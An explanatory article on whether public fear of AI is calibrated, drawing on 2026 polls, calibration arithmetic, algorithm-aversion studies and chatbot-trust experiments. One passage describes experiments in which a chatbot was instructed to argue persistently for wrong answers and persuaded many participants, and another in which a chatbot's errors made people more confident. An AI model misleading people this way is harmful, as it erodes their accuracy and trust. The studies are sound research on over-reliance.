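# Telling calibrated public concern about AI from bias

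## What do people fear about AI, and when is a fear calibrated?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry ordinary people report that AI systems, or the people who use them, may take jobs, fill the news with fakes, help criminals or, at the extreme, end human life. Polling organisations measure it by asking a sample of a country's adults the same questions. In the United States, most adults now report such worry, and some officials, executives and scholars call it irrational. They may mean that people overestimate how likely a harm is, mind it more than the critics do, or want a remedy the critics dislike. Only a wrong judgment of likelihood is a plain mistake of fact, and showing that someone has made one requires a particular kind of evidence.

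### The polls of autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% had little or no concern. In the same poll, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none.

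Asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans named humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. An official who responds to public fear by explaining that software has no desire to conquer people is addressing the concern that only a third ranked higher.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press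 story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that, in September, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together. Respondents could hear warnings about AI from people in the industry as well as from films.

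The reliability of such figures depends a good deal on how pollsters find their respondents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for Our World in Data, all of which recruited people at random. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, and gave an example of why. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. Wording also affects the answers, but not enough to reverse the balance in any of Roser's five surveys.

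Britons answer much as Americans do. YouGov polled 1,287 adults in the United Kingdom online, and 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, with 29% of the whole sample very concerned. YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers, so Roser's warning applies to the British number, even though it is close to the American one. Britons also fear everyday harms. When the UK's official statistics agency, the ONS, asked adults in 2026 how AI might harm their own lives, 81% named the difficulty of telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime.

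Much of the world is more positive about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a separate Pew survey, also of 37 countries, in which pessimism about jobs outweighed optimism and concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries. The two surveys are compatible, since a person can like a technology and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

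### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If a person is calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen, about 60% of those they give a 60% chance, and so on for every probability they state.

Suppose four neighbours consider the same 50 possible harms from AI in the coming year, such as a particular bank losing money to a cloned voice, or a particular hospital finding a dangerous error by a diagnostic program. Of these, 20 are far-fetched and 30 are more plausible. By the end of the year, 2 of the far-fetched harms and 12 of the plausible ones have happened, 14 in all.

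| | Chance given to each far-fetched harm (20) | Chance given to each plausible harm (30) | Number of harms this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 40% | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| Ben | 30% | 70% | 6 + 21 = 27 |
| Carla | 2% | 15% | 0.4 + 4.5 = about 5 |
| Dev | 28% | 28% | 5.6 + 8.4 = 14 |

Ana is calibrated. Ben expected nearly twice as many harms as happened, and Carla expected about a third as many as happened. A *miscalibrated fear* is systematically too strong or too weak for the risk it is about, so Carla is miscalibrated as well as Ben, although people rarely call calm irrational. Dev gave 50 harms a 28% chance each, and exactly 28% of them happened, so Dev is also calibrated. But Dev's forecasts are nearly useless to a bank or a hospital deciding what to guard against, so a good forecaster needs more than calibration.

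Calibration is also a property of a whole set of judgments. Ana gave a 40% chance to the fraud at one bank. Neither outcome would show that she was wrong, because a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Even if someone is exactly right to give 40% to each of thirty independent harms, anywhere from 7 to 17 of them will happen about nineteen times in twenty, so a count of 8 or 16 would not show that the forecasts were miscalibrated. AI harms may also not be independent. Criminals can use one cheap voice-cloning tool to empty accounts at many banks in the same month, and thirty forecasts would then provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

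Forecasts of human extinction are the hardest to score this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check them. One person might give AI a 10% chance of ending humanity within ten years, and another 0.1%. Both think humanity will probably survive the decade. If it does, the evidence will favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.999 against 0.9).

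Poll questions seldom ask for a probability. The 73% in the survey by Quinnipiac University Poll is the share of respondents who are worried, not a probability, and nobody can work back from it to the chance each of them has in mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred has good reason to be very concerned. Roser takes the same figure to mean that 73% believe there is a risk, which is a safe reading only if "a risk" means any chance above zero.

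A poll for the news outlet Politico, which Landymore summarised, did better. Among more than 2,000 American adults, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Still, "moderate" may mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another. Fears about work are easier to test. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten of the British public agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The prediction gives a quantity and a date, so researchers can check it against job counts in 2030, though the word "could" means it would not be strictly false if the jobs survived.

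### Likelihood, severity and remedy

A fear usually has three parts: how likely the person thinks the harm is, how bad it would be, and what someone should do about it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, touched on all three when the Associated Press interviewed him for the story in Fortune. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and his own job would be among those lost. He saw nothing he could do to control AI in general.

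Strictly speaking, calibration applies only to the likelihood. Driverless freight either takes over that road by a certain year or it does not, and a person who makes enough such forecasts builds a track record.

The severity of a harm is partly a factual matter. A person can forecast how many drivers will lose their jobs and how much less they will earn afterwards, then check the forecast. But how heavily to weigh the drivers' loss against cheaper freight for everyone else is a question of value, which counting outcomes can't answer.

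Values matter again in deciding whether a remedy is worthwhile. Suppose a safety measure costs C and would remove a danger that has probability p of causing damage L. By expected loss, the measure is worth having when p × L > C, or p > C/L. Two people might agree that p is 2% but disagree about how bad the damage would be. One thinks it would be 100 times as bad as the cost of the measure, so her threshold is 1% and she wants the measure. The other thinks it would be 20 times as bad, so his threshold is 5% and he does not. Both may be perfectly calibrated, and neither can prove the other wrong with a better forecast.

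Americans who see a serious risk from AI do not all want to pause its development. In the Politico poll, about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, but only 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify an outright pause, so at least about 18% saw a moderate chance or worse and did not back one. Landymore noted that the "almost certain" group split evenly between people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and people who voted for Donald Trump, while 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured the pause. Many people chose a middle course when pollsters offered one. In the Quinnipiac University Poll survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people,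 and more preferred slowing development than stopping it.

Nobody can call the 64% who say "too fast" miscalibrated from that answer alone. It is a judgment about pace that depends partly on beliefs about how likely different outcomes are, and a critic would have to find out what those beliefs are and test them. Much the same is true of the 74% who distrust AI company leaders and the 53% who expect more harm than good, since people who compare harm with good must also decide how much each harm and benefit counts.

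### Bias and its benchmark

Critics of public fear more often say "biased" than "miscalibrated". *Bias* is a systematic departure from a stated *benchmark*, which is whatever the judgment is compared with. Because the departure must be systematic, a person who overrates some dangers and underrates others by as much is inaccurate but not biased towards fear. Critics tend not to state their benchmark.

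Outcomes are the most direct benchmark. They showed that Ben overestimated, since he expected 27 harms in a year that brought 14. Where outcomes are slow to arrive, researchers often compare the public with experts. An *expert* in these studies is someone surveyed for professional knowledge of AI, economics or policy, though each study defines the group differently. A gap between public and expert estimates shows that the two groups disagree, but whether it also shows public bias depends on how accurate the experts are. Suppose the public gives each harm in a set a 30% chance, experts give each 10%, and 30% of the harms then happen. The public would look alarmist compared with the experts, even though its estimates were calibrated and the experts' were too low.

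A third benchmark is whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, which can be checked without waiting to see what happens. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe before 2040 and a 10% chance to one before 2050 has made a mistake, because any catastrophe before 2040 is also a catastrophe before 2050. Consistency is a weak test, though, because a person can consistently believe that extinction is certain or that it is impossible.

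The claim that people are biased about AI may mean that they expect more harm than occurs, that they expect more harm than experts do, or that their beliefs contradict one another. Evidence for any one of these does little to support the other two.

Psychologists call these judgments *risk perception*, which is how people judge the size and acceptability of a danger. Finding a danger less acceptable is different from thinking it more likely, so a woman who minds a danger more because a company imposed it on her without asking may still judge its size correctly.

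### Whose fear?

Figures for "the public" average over groups that differ, sometimes by a lot. In the AP-NORC survey that Labow reported, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about that outcome, a gap that did not exist in 2023. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The relationship between age and concern varies between surveys. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found that, across 25 countries, older adults, women and people with less education were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. In the American AP-NORC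 survey, people under 30 expressed more concern than people of 60 or over.

A population's average estimate can be calibrated even when no individual's estimates are. Suppose half of a population gives a 5% chance to each of a long list of harms and the other half gives 55%. The average is 30%, so if 30% of the harms occur, the public is calibrated on average even though every member is off by 25 points. Something similar may be true of the fear of extinction, since 17% of Americans are almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and 22% see almost no risk. Whatever the real chance is, at least one of those groups is far from it.

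National differences raise the same problem. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that AI products make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. Some of that difference may be calibrated, because people in different economies face different risks to their jobs. But the risk of human extinction is the same for everyone, so if people in one country think it is many times more likely than people in another do, at least one of the two groups is miscalibrated, possibly the less worried one.

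## Do people distrust algorithms more than the evidence warrants?

It is easy to check whether a formula predicts students' results better than an admissions officer does, and psychologists have made comparisons of that kind since the 1950s. The formulas usually do better, and one review of 136 studies found them about 10% more accurate than human forecasters on average. If people still prefer the human, they seem to distrust the formula more than its record warrants. There are no outcomes yet against which to check the claim that AI will wipe out half of entry-level office jobs.

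*Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to choose human judgment over an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. In this research, an algorithm can be anything from a short statistical formula to a chatbot.

### A paid choice between a person and a model

The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as a business school admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each one's success as a percentile among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same forecasts from the same data.

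Before making forecasts for ten more applicants, each participant then had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth would earn a dollar.

Before the choice, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups practiced on 15 applicants and learned the true result each time. One of these groups made its own forecasts, one saw the model's, and one did both. A control group skipped the practice. Participants later estimated how often each method would come within five percentiles of the true result. The actual rate can be calculated from the bonuses each method would have earned.

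| Group in Study 1 | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Expected hits by the model | Expected hits by oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw neither | 3.04 | 47% | 37% |
| Saw only their own forecasts | 3.17 | 48% | 27% |
| Saw only the model's forecasts | 2.49 | 28% | 33% |
| Saw both | 2.63 | 37% | 32% |
| Actual hits | | about 18% | about 14% |

In all four studies that varied whether people had seen the model at work, those who had seen it chose it significantly less often than those who had not. Before seeing any results, participants either favoured the model or split about evenly. After seeing the model perform, most bet on the human. Seeing the human's errors had no comparable effect, even though those errors were larger.

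The group that saw both methods is the most informative, because its members had seen the evidence. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people in this group (about 82%) saw the model beat the human, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model win, the drop in choosing the model was still significant in three of the four studies, but not in Study 3a (p = 0.11).

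Vanity explains only part of this. In Study 4, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model err still made them less willing to choose it. They were, however, more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. The effect was much the same with a different task. In Studies 3a and 3b, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the human forecasters made 90 to 97% more error than the model.

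The table also gives only mixed evidence that people were irrational. People who had seen neither method forecast expected the model to be right 47% of the time, but it was right about 18% of the time. Those who watched it forecast expected 28%, so their view of the model was better calibrated. Their mistake was in comparing it with themselves, because they still expected their own forecasts to be right 33% of the time, more than twice the true rate. The group that saw both methods expected the model to do slightly better than they would, but still tended not to choose it. Among participants who were equally confident in the two methods, a majority chose the human.

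This mistake cost participants a little money. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts.

### The same advice under two labels

Later papers often cite that work as proof that people trust humans more than computers. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, objected that it shows only what happens after people watch an algorithm fail. They tested how people treat advice from an algorithm whose results they have not seen, and compared it with advice from other people rather than with the participant's own opinion.

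Their measure is *weight on advice*, the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds and is then advised that he weighs 163. Her weight on advice is 0 if she stays at 143, 1 if she adopts 163, and 0.45 if she moves to 152, which is 9 of the 20 pounds between the two estimates.

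In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight in this way. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both labels were accurate, because the number was an average of earlier guesses, and averaging is a simple algorithm. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labeled as other people's. This tendency to give advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person is called *algorithm appreciation*.

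People also relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice by 0.14, but people favoured the algorithm by about 0.11.

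Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task and the paid choice from Dietvorst's third study, but didn't show anyone the model's past results. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore people's confidence in their own judgment, which also makes them discount advice from other humans.

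Professionals gave advice the least weight. Logg and colleagues put four questions to 70 people who worked in American national security and to 301 people from an online panel. Three were forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The professionals largely disregarded the advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. When it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the online panel made more accurate forecasts than the professionals. The professionals lost accuracy because they resisted advice in general, but the accuracy comparison rests on only three events. The advice on one of those, about sanctions after a cyberattack, was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened.

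People can prefer an algorithm and still trust it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told one group that their advice came from a single randomly chosen participant, and another group that an algorithm had derived it from the estimates of 314 participants. If everyone's guesses have independent errors of the same typical size, an average of *n* guesses should get a weight of *n*/(*n* + 1) against one's own guess. That is 1/2 for the single participant and 314/315, or almost 1, for the algorithm.

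| Source of the advice | Weight it deserved | Weight people gave it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| An algorithm using 314 people's estimates | about 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

These people relied more on the algorithm than on the human adviser, but they still relied on it less than its accuracy warranted, and they underused it by more than they underused the human. The same data can therefore support both "people over-trust machines" and "people under-trust machines", depending on whether the benchmark is the human adviser or accuracy.

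### What 163 studies add up to

Studies have found mixed results. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 measured effects from 163 studies of 82,078 people. Each study compared how people responded to an AI system and to a human in the same setting. The paper reports results as *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and a positive *d* here means that people preferred the AI.

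Qin and colleagues proposed that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on whether they see the AI as more capable than a human at the task and whether they feel the task needs *personalization*, meaning attention to them as individuals. Coders rated every setting on both factors. People preferred the AI where it seemed more capable and personalization seemed unnecessary (*d* = 0.27), and preferred humans in all other settings (*d* = −0.50). By the usual interpretation of *d*, about 61% of people judging the AI in the favourable settings would rate it above the average rating for the human, compared with about 31% in the other settings.

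*Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an article from MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that people welcome AI for forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, where it does as well as people or better, because they want the judgment to fit them as individuals. People may also see the same tool differently, as when a recruiter considers ranking CVs impersonal work but the applicants find it very personal.

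In one analysis in the supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues split the settings at the median rating for capability and for personalization, then report all four combinations separately. The brackets show 80% prediction intervals, the range in which the true effect in a comparable new study should fall eight times out of ten.

| | Personalization less necessary | Personalization more necessary |
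|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | +0.20 (−0.26 to 0.66) | −0.36 (−0.88 to 0.15) |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 (−1.87 to 0.46) | −0.40 (−1.15 to 0.35) |

The averages are clear, but all four intervals include zero. For example, someone who knew only that a task was impersonal and that AI seemed bad at it could not be confident that people in the next study would prefer the human. The general claim that people are averse to algorithms therefore does not reliably predict how they will respond to a particular algorithm.

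The result for capable AI on personal tasks holds up better than those for the other three combinations. When Qin and colleagues removed eight outlying results, its interval shrank to between −0.67 and −0.19, and when they dropped the weaker half of the studies, it ran from −0.52 to −0.26. Each estimate rests on at most 14 samples of people. Still, the most repeatable form of aversion seems to be wanting a human even while accepting that the machine is good.

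Qin and colleagues also found stronger aversion in countries with more education and more internet use. This is some evidence against the view that aversion comes from unfamiliarity with technology, though a pattern across countries need not hold for the individuals in them.

These effects don't measure error. The coders rated how capable the AI seemed, and people who avoid an AI that is worse than a human are making a good decision. *From Tools to Agents*, a separate meta-analysis of 287 effects and over 119,000 people, also finds that capability is among the main influences on whether people accept AI, which is what we would expect of sensible users.

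### When is the preference a mistake?

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, noticed that writers use the phrase "algorithm aversion" whether people prefer a human when the algorithm is known to be better, when nobody knows which is better, or when the human is better. The preference looks like a serious mistake only when the algorithm is better, and even then Sunstein and Gaffe allow that there may be a good reason to want a human in the particular case.

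They list five main causes: a desire to stay in control, a moral or emotional reaction against being judged by a machine, a belief that human experts know things the algorithm does not, ignorance of why algorithms do well, and a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. Ignorance and the harsher reaction to errors can plainly distort people's judgment of an algorithm's accuracy. The belief about human experts is true in some fields and false in others. The desire for control and the moral or emotional reaction concern what people want, so accuracy alone cannot settle whether they are warranted.

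The best evidence against Dietvorst's original explanation, that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than their own, comes from people with diabetes. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin examined 221,000 decisions about insulin doses, in which patients could use an algorithm's dose or rely on their own judgment. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm less after its mistakes than they increased it after their own, which is the opposite of what Dietvorst's explanation predicts.

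Lin then ran a laboratory experiment to find out why. People judged the algorithm more harshly than themselves when they decided only once, as in Dietvorst's 2015 study, but judged themselves more harshly when they decided repeatedly. Dietvorst's participants made a single choice that bound them for the rest of the session, while a patient can choose again at the next meal. Lin reported these results in a short seminar abstract that doesn't give the size of either effect, so they count for less than the five published studies. But they come from real decisions that affect health, and most everyday use of software is repeated.

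A second explanation is that people want a chance at a perfect answer. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. To most people, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than that between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

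This can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the displeasure an error causes grows with its square root. An algorithm that is always off by 9 causes a displeasure of 3. A human who is perfect half the time and off by 20 the other half has a larger average error, 10, but causes an average displeasure of only about 2.2. A person who feels this way will pick the human, particularly in fields so unpredictable that no algorithm can be near perfect very often.

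Whether it is irrational to prefer an erratic forecaster with a better chance of a near-perfect answer depends on the value of a near miss. A publisher that earns money only from bestsellers should prefer an editor who is often far off but occasionally finds one. A hospital where harm grows in proportion to the size of each error should prefer the forecaster with the smaller average error. In one experiment described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, people paid more for a forecasting model with a better chance of perfection even though it offered the same expected earnings as its rivals, so on average the extra payment gained them nothing.

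This explanation does not account for the 2015 result. In those studies, participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to be perfect. In Study 3b, among people who rated the model's chances of perfection above their own, 63% of those who had not seen it err bet on it, against 55% of those who had. A wish for perfection may still lead people to reject algorithms in another way. In a further account from Chicago Booth, Dietvorst argues that people start from human judgment and ask whether the algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. A driver makes this mistake if she rejects a self-driving car because it sometimes crashes, without asking how often she would crash herself.

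People may also lack the evidence they need to judge an algorithm. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a mathematical model of this problem by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of the ESMT business school in Berlin. For example, a doctor might use a machine to help her decide on biopsies. If she orders a biopsy, the laboratory result shows whether the machine was right. If she overrules the machine and sends the patient home, she often never finds out. She therefore doesn't learn the outcome of most cases in which they disagreed, and those outcomes would have taught her whether to trust the machine or herself.

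De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a doctor can keep occasionally overruling a better machine indefinitely, even if she correctly updates her beliefs on everything she sees. She can also come to believe wrongly that the machine is the better judge. The problem is missing information, which a hospital could collect by following up with the patients who went home.

Morewedge (2022) argues in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion* that people overrate themselves and other humans, mainly in areas where their identity is at stake, rather than disliking algorithms in general. Logg's 88% and 66% fit this well. On this account people are still mistaken, but explaining how safe or clever the software is cannot correct them, because they are overestimating humans.

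*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies set in financial technology. The experts in these studies thought AI handled explicit knowledge well, the sort that can be written down as a rule or figure, but doubted its grasp of the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. Whether they took AI's advice depended on what the advice was. They may be wrong about AI's limits, but showing this would require comparing AI's results with experts' on judgments that need tacit knowledge.

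Moral objection is the hardest case for a test based on accuracy. In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz and colleagues (2021) varied the stakes of a decision and found that people avoided the algorithm more often as the consequences grew more serious. They call this a tragedy because people reject the better method when success matters most. They are right if success is all that matters. But a defendant may want a judge who can hear her out and answer for the ruling, and she may want this more when she faces prison than when she faces a parking fine. That gives her a reason to accept a somewhat less accurate decision, but not to believe that the judge is more accurate. If she trusts the judge's predictions more because she wants a human to decide, she is making an error that evidence can expose.

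### Trusting chatbots too much

Most of this evidence predates widespread chatbot use. Dietvorst's model gave a percentile, while a chatbot explains its answers in fluent prose, answers nearly any question and responds to objections. Recent experiments find that people trust chatbots too much at least as often as too little.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 hard reasoning questions, each with two options, and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In some conditions the adviser was a chatbot instructed to always argue for the right answer, and in others it was a chatbot instructed to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback,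 the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

People lost trust after seeing errors, as they had in 2015, but here that was the calibrated response. Whether losing trust is wise depends on whether the machine is still better than the alternative. Without feedback, people had little to go on, since students had scored only 47% on questions like these, slightly below chance. Taking a confident adviser's word was a reasonable start, but they kept doing it. In a fourth experiment, participants followed chatbot advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Unlike Logg's labels, those were real conversations, so the gap may partly reflect the chatbots' skill in arguing.

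AI advice can affect people's confidence more than their answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong, so reliance on it couldn't be explained as sensible delegation. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time.

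In the third experiment, with no money at stake, participants without AI answered 28% of questions correctly and rated their confidence at 29.6 on average. If those ratings are percentages, this group was close to calibrated. Participants with AI available got 10% right, and their confidence averaged 75.9. When participants with AI were paid for right answers and charged for wrong ones, they asked for advice less often and got 17% right, but their confidence hardly changed. Marcoccia and colleagues liken this to what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender," in which people who consult an erring AI become less accurate and more confident.

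These experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but not how often the advice is bad. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak chatbot, and stronger models answered many of the same questions correctly.

When advice is right most of the time, people still reject some correct advice and follow some wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people with an AI system that gave correct advice on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of all trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those cases. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and followed about 61% of the wrong advice. Even if every override of wrong advice produced the right answer, participants were correct on only about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

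More elaborate presentations of the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. People accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice with one interface, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% with another. The presentation seemed only to raise or lower their trust in all the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Other experiments found a similar pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 77% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, on a set of questions where it was usually wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), greater trust in a chatbot was associated with higher accuracy when its answer was correct and lower accuracy when it was not. Knowing the subject offers some protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public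 recruited online made decisions about tutoring, and when a bare AI label was wrong, the tutors erred 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. This seems to conflict with Logg's finding that security professionals were less accurate because they resisted advice. But both may be true, since experts who rely on their own judgment lose accuracy when the advice is good and gain it when the advice is bad.

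People seem less distrustful of AI advice when a decision has no correct answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 400 Korean employees a hypothetical pension to invest, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. 81% of participants revised their plans, and those who did moved about halfway toward the recommendation, much as people usually do with human advice. The advice changed how much risk participants took but didn't detectably improve their return for that risk, so it is hard to say whether they followed it too much or too little.

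### Choosing an adviser and fearing for society

In each of these experiments, a person faced one decision and could accept or refuse advice. The 73% of Americans who worry that AI could threaten human survival were answering a different sort of question, and so was the truck driver who expects to lose his job. Dietvorst's students bet on the less accurate forecaster, but that is not a good reason to discount these worries.

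A high opinion of AI increases several of the most common fears about it. Self-driving trucks will take drivers' jobs only if they drive well, and scammers who clone voices to steal money need the voices to be convincing. If people underrated algorithms across the board, as the theory of algorithm aversion suggests, they should worry less about these things. In a Quinnipiac University poll, most Americans who said which AI danger concerned them more chose people using AI to do harm, and that danger does not shrink as AI's forecasts improve.

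A program can be a good choice for one patient and still be dangerous if every hospital uses it. Suppose a country's radiologists miss 10% of cases of a certain cancer, each missing different ones, and a program misses 8%. A patient is right to choose the program. But if every hospital buys it, and the 8% are all cases of one unusual type, a second opinion can no longer save a patient with that type, because the second hospital will run the same program. A patient's trust in the program's advice and a health minister's unease about its spread can therefore both be calibrated.

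The chatbot studies come closest to supporting a public fear, because they show that people in a laboratory can believe confident machines that are wrong. The harm outside the laboratory depends on how often the advice is wrong, how often users find out, and what they do with it in the meantime. None of the experiments was designed to measure that.

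## Why do the public and experts rate the same risk differently?

Officials who call public fear of a technology irrational are usually comparing it with expert opinion. Psychologists began measuring the gap between the two in the 1970s, when Americans were fighting over nuclear power and its opponents became the standard example of people whose fears went beyond the evidence. Such a gap can arise because lay people misjudge how much harm a technology does, or because they judge the harm about right but count other things as part of the risk. Recent surveys comparing AI researchers with the public have revived the dispute over what explains the gap.

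### Thirty hazards and nine scales

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, the founding study of the *psychometric paradigm*, in 1978. Researchers using this approach measure perceived risk with rating scales, then look for the qualities of a hazard that predict the ratings. The 1978 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

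Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the procedure with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013. Some participants judged each hazard's risk of death and others its benefits to society. Each person ranked the 30 hazards, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the safest hazard. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each hazard was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They also rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. These are the average ratings for three of the hazards.

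| Quality | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) to those exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) to science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
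| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

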